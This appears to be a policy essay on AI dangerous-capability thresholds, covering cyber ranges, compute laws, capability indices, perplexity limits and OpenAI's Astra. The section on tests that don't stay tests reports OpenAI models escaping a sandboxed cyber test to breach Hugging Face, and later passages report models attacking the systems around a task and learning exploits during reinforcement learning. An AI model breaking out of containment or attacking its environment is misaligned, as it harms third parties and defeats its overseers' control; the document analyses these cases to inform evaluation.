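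The lack of active defenders could matter more. Nobody has published results for this network with a security team fighting back, but a simple calculation shows how defenders could lower the success rate. If they have the same independent chance d of noticing and stopping the attacker at each step, the attacker gets through all 32 steps with probability (1 − d)³². The next table shows that probability multiplied by 60%, Mythos Preview's later success rate without defenders.

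| Chance of being stopped at each step | Chance of getting through 32 steps | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 1% | 72% | 43% |
| 2% | 52% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |

A security team that catches only one step in 20 would cut the attack's success rate by four-fifths. The reduction is this large mainly because the attack has many steps at which it could be caught. This suggests that testing without defenders distorts results more for long attacks than for short ones.

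The calculation may exaggerate the effect. AISI did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so it had little incentive to avoid them. With that incentive, it might take actions that are harder to detect or find a route with fewer steps. Real defenders also vary in effectiveness, as CISA's tests of a water utility and a government body showed. The chance of being stopped could be close to zero in many organisations.

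AISI's Zero Energy results show that automated defences alone no longer stop the best models, but the effect of a live security team remains unknown. Evaluators could measure it by running the same models on two copies of a network, only one of them with a working security team, and comparing the success rates. The defenders should have modern tools, because AI is changing their work too. CSIS reports that after the July breach, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

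### Software and office work

Evaluators often summarise progress on longer tasks with a time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours completes about half the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours. According to CSIS, AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling every few months.

A time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. A model may easily complete an hour-long programming task but be unable to do laboratory work that would take a person just as long. A person would need about 20 hours to attack AISI's company network, but a model that can do so doesn't necessarily have a 20-hour horizon in the laboratory, where participants in the Active Site trial had up to 156 hours. The 50% success rate is also a convention, and the horizon would be shorter if a user needed the model to succeed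 90% of the time.

Programming tasks usually have a clear goal and a result that a computer can often check, but much office work has neither. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on only 2.5% of projects, although models already looked impressive on many shorter tests.

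By November 2026 the best result was 41.3%, by Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that score and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 2025 it was right to dismiss high benchmark scores because agents couldn't do real jobs, but that argument lost most of its force within 13 months.

Anthropic reports that its new models took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check. But Fable 5.2, the same underlying model, fell short of the professional on nearly three-fifths of the freelance projects. The proof was extremely difficult, but its goal was exact. A design for a client may be much easier to produce and still fail because the client wanted something slightly different.

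If used for a threshold, the index could understate or overstate how dangerous a model is. It gives no credit for work that is nearly good enough, even though a person could correct the last few mistakes, just as an attacker could help a model past the stage where it gets stuck. But nobody is trying to stop the work in a freelance project. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is therefore good evidence that unclear goals are becoming less of an obstacle, but weak evidence about whether models can succeed against opponents.

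### When a test doesn't stay a test

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the isolated environment of a cyber test and breached Hugging Face. Evaluators normally assume that what happens in a test environment won't affect anything outside it, and in this case that assumption failed. CSIS reports that other frontier models have also escaped controlled cyber tests.

The escape undermined the test as a measurement. A model that gets the answers from elsewhere may score highly without the skill the questions were meant to test. This is the main exception to the rule that a score can't exceed a system's best performance. An evaluator who saw only the score would overestimate that skill and miss the more serious ability to break out.

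The breach was still evidence from a real environment, with systems that a company was trying to protect. It showed that such models could attack more than practice networks. But to estimate a success rate, an investigator would also need to know how many times models had tried to get out and failed, and whether other companies' systems would have been as easy to compromise.

The breach also complicates the idea that a model holds back when it recognises a test. These models attacked in pursuit of a better score, so the test made their capability more visible, but in a place where nobody had planned to measure it.

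In 2026, after incidents of this kind, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations. The change was modest, but it meant that Anthropic was treating behaviour during a test as evidence about deployment, whatever the test was meant to measure.

Evaluators should describe the test environment as including anything the model could reach if the isolation failed. Tighter isolation makes this set smaller but also makes the test less realistic. CSIS argues that tests shouldn't reproduce the most sensitive environments perfectly, and that evaluators should disclose the resulting limitations.

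### What would justify extrapolation

Newer models have closed several gaps that once made test results look like poor guides to reality. They answer expert biology questions far better than experts do, get through automated defences, and complete a large minority of freelance projects. It is much less certain whether three other gaps have closed: practical laboratory work by novices using 2026 models, attacks against a live security team, and the reliability of the isolation around a test. The earlier successes are not evidence that these gaps have closed, because each involves an obstacle that the easier tests left out.

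To get better evidence, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone, and people using AI on the same task. The AI-only results help show whether the people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answers. This matters for extrapolation because a result that depends on the users' skill will change with the users, while one that depends on the model alone may not.

They also suggest testing a harmless task before using it as a substitute for a dangerous one. It should predict performance on other harmless tasks that are about as similar to it as the dangerous task is. Their example of a minimum standard is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means that the substitute explains more than a quarter of the variation in results that weren't used to fit the prediction. That is a weak standard for a threshold decision, since almost three-quarters of the variation could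 remain unexplained, but it would still be better than the usual practice of relying on a substitute because it looks similar.

Running a full trial for every model is impractical. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, comparable to developing some benchmarks, but four people worked on it for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR therefore proposes running a trial about every six months to help evaluators interpret the cheaper tests they run on each new model.

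Vaccaro and colleagues would connect the two with a regression, a formula that estimates uplift from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is the success rate of people with AI divided by the success rate of people without it, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from earlier trials. The Active Site trial let participants choose among several models, so it provides only one estimate of U, which can't show how uplift changes as benchmark scores rise. Even two trials a year would add only four more estimates in two years, too few to determine many weights.

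The formula would be most reliable for models similar to those in the trials. It could fail for a model that overcomes a new obstacle, for example by correctly choosing materials that earlier models got wrong. Developers should then run another trial instead of extrapolating from earlier results. Waiting for that trial is a reasonable risk only if they can still tighten safeguards afterwards, which they can't do once anyone can download the weights.

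The same approach would work for cyber ranges. If live defenders stopped about 70% of otherwise successful attacks by each of three successive models, an evaluator would have some basis for applying a similar reduction to the next one. If the share instead fell from 70% to 50% and then 30%, the evaluator would know that the old reduction no longer applied. An evaluator needs repeated comparisons, not just one pair of results, to tell whether the gap is stable.

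A finding of no significant difference should not count as evidence of safety by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to state in advance the smallest uplift that would be dangerous, such as a fivefold increase, recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and test whether the result rules it out. By the fivefold standard, the Active Site trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but if a doubling would already be dangerous, the trial does not settle whether these models give novices dangerous uplift.

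## Compute, capability indices and text prediction as general triggers

Laboratory trials and realistic cyber ranges are too slow and expensive to run on every new model, so lawmakers and developers also use general triggers, which don't mention any dangerous task or setting. A trigger may be based on the computing power used in training, an index that combines many benchmarks, or a score for how well a model predicts text. It is useful for safety only to the extent that it predicts what a model could do in environments that matter for risk.

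### Compute thresholds in law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can work this out before training starts.

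The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't list the tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a simpler indicator of generality. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines make exceptions for narrow models, such as one that can only transcribe speech.

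The Act has a stricter tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Providers must test these models and reduce serious risks. A model belongs in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, using evidence such as benchmark results, the tools the model can use and how many people use it.

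California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses much the same definitions. Both laws impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

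The same amount of compute can produce very different capabilities. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in the example Anthropic uses in its policy, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 takes about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027. Models below a fixed compute threshold can therefore be more capable each year.

This may already be a problem for the American laws. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these included models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish was describing single training runs, so some of the models could exceed 10²⁶ under California's broader count. The EU threshold is a tenth as high, which leaves more room for error.

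Compute thresholds also don't account for how people use a model after training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives pretraining compute, the compute used to teach a model to predict text, as an example of how a proxy can fail. Early rules relied on it, but developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Narrow biological tools can also be dangerous with far less compute than a general model.

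The best defence of these laws is that they use compute mainly to decide who has to investigate further. California requires a large frontier developer to publish how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and the EU requires evaluations of models with systemic risk. If a harmless model exceeds the compute threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, which is a much smaller error than banning the model. Missing a dangerous model that stays below the threshold is a more serious error, because the law may not require anyone to examine it closely.

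### "Frontier" as a relative position

Some definitions compare models with one another instead of using compute. Brundage and colleagues call a general-purpose system "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad set of general benchmarks. They quote a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, under which a frontier model must outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum's comparison can use either conventional benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, so its definition can take danger into account.

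A relative definition keeps up with better training methods, but whether a model is covered depends on how fast other models improve. Suppose the best system scores 174 on some index and the best score a year earlier was 160. A model scoring 165 is a frontier model. If progress had been slower and the earlier best had been 172, the same model would not count, even though any dangerous capabilities it had would be identical.

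A model can also stop being "frontier" by getting older, even though its ability to help someone make a weapon hasn't changed. Society may have better defences by then, but the definition doesn't depend on whether it does. A relative definition is therefore better for identifying which new models deserve attention than for deciding when safeguards can end.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition misses specialised systems that have dangerous capabilities but poor general scores. They suggest setting one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks, any of which would trigger an audit. They also suggest letting knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, which would reduce the drawbacks of setting the general threshold low.

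### One index from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to put general capability on a single scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built it using item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The method estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model.

Models can be compared without all being tested on the same benchmarks. If models A and B have both been tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's results link the two benchmarks and allow A to be compared with C. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that Anthropic used this method in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, combining its internal benchmarks with public ones.

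On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Six days later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. The units have no natural meaning, much like IQ points, but the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead represented roughly four months of progress.

The index's environment distribution consists of the benchmarks its makers include. A benchmark has the most influence when it separates the models being compared, because one that every model passes or every model fails cannot show which is better. So harder benchmarks matter more as models improve. This is a sensible way to measure progress, but how well a test separates models doesn't indicate how much harm someone could do with the skill it measures.

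Models with similar scores on the index can also perform very differently on other tests. Fable 5.2 scored only five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but its work matched or beat the professional's on about twice as many freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

A combined index has a clear advantage over a single benchmark because its maintainers can replace tests that no longer distinguish between models. The newsletter Understanding AI traces how scores rose on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%, and companies have largely stopped reporting the results. A trigger set at 90% on MMLU would have been of some use in 2023, but a regulator could now learn almost nothing from it about how new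 models differ.

### How well a model predicts text

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Its formula is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average of −ln pᵢ is the model's loss, so the loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Lower values of both are better.

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying these gives the whole text a probability of 0.01. The loss is −ln(0.01) / 4 = 1.15, and the perplexity is 3.16. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

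The score depends on how software divides text into tokens. If the same text were divided into two longer tokens and the model still gave the whole text a probability of 0.01, the loss would be 2.30 per token and the perplexity 10. Researchers can correct for this, for example by measuring loss per character.

The score also depends on the text. The next table gives two imaginary models' losses on code, on prose and on two mixtures.

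| Model | Code | Prose | Half code | 80% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Model B predicts better when half the text is code, but Model A predicts better when 80% of it is. The mixture of text plays the same role as the weights in an environment distribution, so whoever selects the text also sets those weights.

This problem seems to be smaller in practice than in the example. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of 19 models with downloadable weights on code, web pages and a miscellaneous mixture. The three perplexities correlated strongly, and the choice among them made little difference to the main result. Scores on individual data sets agreed less consistently. A developer who deliberately trained for one kind of text might also weaken the correlation.

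Perplexity doesn't directly test dangerous action, whatever text is used. A model that predicts a security engineer's code well probably knows a lot about security, but the test involves no defenders, tools or deadline. The test also measures the model before reinforcement learning has taught it to use what it knows.

### A proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to help decide when AI companies should hold back. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly make use of that intelligence. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified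 milestone.

Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models on part of the company's own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major new results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70.

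METR found that the trend changed sharply in early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the faster rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out data set is small.

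Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki's proposal has no first limit. It is hard to see how anyone could derive one from loss alone. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A company can see that mathematical breakthroughs came at a loss of 0.76 without knowing whether biological or cyber breakthroughs will come at 0.74 or 0.70.

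OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman developed the proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would need to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement doesn't specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

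### Why similar losses can hide different capabilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index:

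| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Similar for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Similar for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Similar for all three Claude models | 140 |

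A limit that stopped models with losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The loss figures for OpenAI's models can't be compared with Claude's, because each company measures loss on its own code.

Longer trends show the same gap. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Tracking only OpenAI's loss would have missed one of the largest improvements in AI's history. The loss then fell rapidly in 2026.

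Kaplan also argues that developers could manipulate the measure through their training methods or the format of the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. If the test contains a Z, the formula includes the logarithm of zero and perplexity becomes infinite, though the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective or data set was a trick or a legitimate choice.

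When companies advertise benchmark results, they want their models to look as capable as possible, and outsiders worry about scores that are too high. A capability limit reverses this incentive, because a company then benefits when its model looks less capable than it is. A measure that has worked well for years as a private research tool may therefore become less reliable once companies have to keep their scores below a limit.

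Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could still improve their models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". The worry is reasonable because reinforcement learning rewards results and can teach a model to obtain them in ways its developers didn't want. OpenAI's models had learned to coordinate exploits in training before the Hugging Face breach. But no such cap exists, so the objection remains a prediction about how companies would respond.

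Ivanov's data on models released between January 2025 and July 2026 give a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. After accounting for perplexity, capability index scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the frontier of models with downloadable weights (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same pattern held at the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and it might slow progress less if companies moved more staff and computing power into reinforcement learning.

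Larsen and colleagues worry that capabilities could jump when a limit ends. Companies could keep finding better training methods without using them on their largest models, and then relax or break the limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised a similar problem. Larsen and colleagues also recommend limiting progress in training methods, but they support a perplexity limit even without this. They think a reasonable third party could build a shared test set, notice the worst manipulation and improve the rule over time.

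That seems right if the choice is between an imperfect slowdown and none, and if one thinks a slowdown is urgent. The argument is weaker for using perplexity as a capability threshold, because a threshold has to identify the models that need particular safeguards. Slower progress could give people time to prepare for many threats at once, but it would not show whether an existing model can help a novice in a laboratory.

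Kaplan recommends tracking measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and others and support outside evaluators. The added measures address the main gaps in perplexity, but measuring evasion and research speed brings back the problems of elicitation and interpretation that made a simple general measure attractive.

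### What general measures can warn of

The case for general triggers is stronger when they are used as warnings. They are cheap compared with a laboratory trial, and some are available very early. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how much compute it will need. Developers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, when there may still be time to improve security or prepare harder tests.

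Researchers have tried to turn these early signals into predictions about specific abilities. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six forecasting methods. Some predict an agent's benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a measure of general performance, then use that to predict the benchmark score. Such forecasts can help evaluators decide when to have a test ready, but evaluators must still work out what benchmark scores imply about real attacks.

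General measures are also hard to improve by preparing for one test. A company might raise a model's score on a particular biology exam by training it on similar questions, but raising its results on dozens of unrelated benchmarks, or on private text it has never seen, usually requires a better model. This protects against companies that want high scores, but much less against those that want to stay under a limit.

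The most important advantage of general triggers may be that they don't require anyone to list the threats first. If a new model's index score suddenly rises by 15 points, evaluators have a reason to look for new dangers, including ones that no safety framework includes. A targeted cyber test would miss a new kind of biological risk. The general score would not identify that risk either, but a rise in the score could prompt someone to look for it.

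This warning works only for dangers that come from broad improvement, so it would miss a specialised biological tool. It also comes too late if the dangerous ability appears before a noticeable jump.

### A general trigger that starts targeted tests

A two-stage design uses a cheap general trigger to decide which models need expensive, targeted evaluation. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. Such a developer can treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions:

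- It scores below set levels on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below set levels on cheap tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
- The developer hasn't specially trained it on biological or chemical data.

If any condition fails, the developer must meet stricter requirements. It must try hard to get the model to perform dangerous tasks or harmless substitutes for them, and find tasks that the model reliably can't do but would need to master before becoming dangerous. If the developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, it must have the matching safeguards or stop development and deployment.

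The cheap targeted tests belong in the first stage because a general trigger alone can miss dangerous models, which then don't get a full evaluation. Suppose 100 new models include five dangerous ones, and a general trigger flags four of the five, along with 30 harmless models. Evaluators then run 34 full evaluations instead of 100. If a full evaluation recognises a dangerous model 90% of the time, they can expect to find 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 of the five, compared with 4.5 if they tested every model.

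Improving the full evaluation cannot recover the model that the general trigger missed. If that fifth model is a narrow biological system, METR's condition about training data could flag it, and the expected number found would return to 4.5. Even if this condition also flagged six more harmless models, evaluators would run only 41 full evaluations. The first stage should therefore tolerate many false alarms to miss very few dangerous models.

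METR leaves the cut-offs blank and recommends setting them conservatively. Its reference scores are mostly from 2024. On one multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. A developer that chose a cut-off of 50% would begin the stricter measures well before its model matched the experts. Written tests predict practical laboratory success poorly, but that matters less when passing them only leads to more testing.

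The design helps less at the leading companies, whose models passed all these levels long ago, because a general trigger that is always on can't be used to decide when to test again. METR's template addresses this by requiring a new full evaluation when a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as more operations. In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, it grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take between seven and eight months, so the six-month deadline would usually come first.

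The deadline also covers improvements made after training, such as a better scaffold, which change neither training compute nor loss. A capability index would reflect them only if someone reran the benchmarks with the new setup.

Even regular testing would not catch a company that crosses a usage threshold like Anthropic's by giving an old model more access. A two-stage policy therefore also needs to treat major changes in access as a trigger.

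## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Even a full evaluation usually leaves some doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the developer still has to decide what to do. A missed crossing leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, while a false alarm means the developer spends resources on unnecessary safeguards and may hold back a useful model.

A simple rule weighs these errors against each other. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, M the cost of missing a crossing and F the cost of a false alarm. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth adopting when

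p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a missed crossing would cause a loss of 100 units. If unnecessary monitoring would cause a loss of 1 unit, monitoring is worthwhile once p, the probability that the threshold has been crossed, exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If an unnecessary halt to development would cause a loss of 20 units, halting is worthwhile only once p exceeds 20/120, or about 17%. A developer can therefore sensibly start monitoring on much weaker evidence than it would need to halt development.

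Nobody knows the size of these harms precisely, but false alarms clearly do some harm. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked. Many training and evaluation jobs, including some safety research, also had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company expected its limits on the model to block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. A false alarm can therefore make some computers less safe.

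### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. An inconclusive test lets the developer carry on if someone has to show that the model is dangerous, but leads to more safeguards if the developer has to show that it is safe.

Showing that a capability is present is usually easier than ruling it out. One well-documented attack on a real system proves that the model can succeed in at least one environment. To rule the capability out, evaluators need evidence about attempts they never made, with other prompts, scaffolds and targets.

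Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a different burden of proof before and after a model crosses a threshold. After a crossing, it recommends that the developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. But the threshold for automated research counts as met only "if we determine" that its conditions hold, so an inconclusive assessment leaves it unmet.

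A developer can rate a risk correctly without having enough evidence to establish the rating. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) agreed with the rating in May but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement mainly on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

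### What twenty failures can rule out

Suppose a model attempts an attack 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 independent failures is (1 − p)²⁰. Evaluators can rule out a success rate at 95% confidence if that rate would produce 20 straight failures less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

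| Independent trials, all failures | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

The last column matters if an attacker can try repeatedly. A model that failed all 20 tests might still give a persistent attacker a better than three-in-four chance of succeeding.

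These figures assume that the trials are independent, but trials often aren't. The 20 trials might consist of four attempts on each of five networks. If success depends entirely on the network, evaluators have only five independent results, which are too few to rule out a success rate of 45%.

The calculation also applies only to environments like those in the sample. Suppose a threshold covers company networks, with a weight of 0.7, and power stations, with a weight of 0.3, and all 20 failures happened on company networks. The success rate could be 14% on company networks and 100% at power stations, for a weighted average of 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.40. More trials on company networks could not bring this figure below 0.3, because power stations would still be untested.

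A single success in 20 trials is strong evidence that the attack is possible but weak evidence about how often it works, since the true rate could be as low as 0.3% at 95% confidence. One success is therefore enough to cross a threshold worded as "can", but not one worded as "can reliably".

### Safety margins and early warnings

A developer that can't tell exactly when a model will become dangerous can act early. Anthropic tried this in its first policy, with a sixfold buffer in model scale.

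How long this margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a sixfold margin lasts almost ten months. If progress is twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the margin lasts less than five months. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. Over six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the ordinary pace but ninefold at the doubled pace, which would exceed the margin before the next evaluation.

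Weak elicitation also reduces the margin. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. If such techniques help a model as much as doubling its effective compute, leaving them out cuts a sixfold margin to threefold.

After giving up the buffer in 2024, Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed little risk as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. Without a number, there was no agreed way to tell how far a model was from the threshold.

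An early-warning test also provides a margin, because a model should pass it before it can do the dangerous task. The test is useful only while some models still fail it. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* listed developing new ways to assess research ability as a goal because the existing tests were saturating, with models scoring too close to the top for further gains to show.

### OpenAI's Astra

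On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI had not yet shown that the capability was present, but it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had committed to slowing down one of its own models because of cyber risk before.

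Over the next 25 days, OpenAI gathered more direct evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But Astra's training data may have been contaminated with information about these flaws, so the model may have reproduced published solutions.

OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI reports that Astra got V8 to run code of Astra's choosing much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing far less text. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that had not been public, so memorisation is a much less likely explanation for those attacks.

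Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In each case, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The browser attack escaped the isolation meant to contain harmful web pages, and the operating-system attack turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its first model at that level, and released it to the public two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The designation changed the conditions for release but did not prevent it, because OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders later. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

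The safeguards needed separate evidence. In tests that tried to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, so about one in 12 still got through, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Another test measured whether models would attack the systems around a difficult task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. As in a capability test, a score of zero is more reassuring when there are more runs. Astra's true rate could still be as high as 14% if there were 20 runs, or 1% if there were 299.

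### How many systems is "many"?

OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The published evidence covers far fewer kinds of system than that. The 20 newer flaws were all in one piece of software, and the expert work covered one browser and one operating system. ExploitBench and its replacement also started from flaws that other people had found, so they mainly tested whether Astra could exploit flaws, not discover them.

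OpenAI can reply that browsers and operating systems are unusually informative targets. Their makers work hard to defend them, so a model that can break both can probably break much less defended software too. They also run on a great many computers, including many in hospitals, banks and governments. If "many systems" means many machines, a single unknown flaw in a common operating system could be enough.

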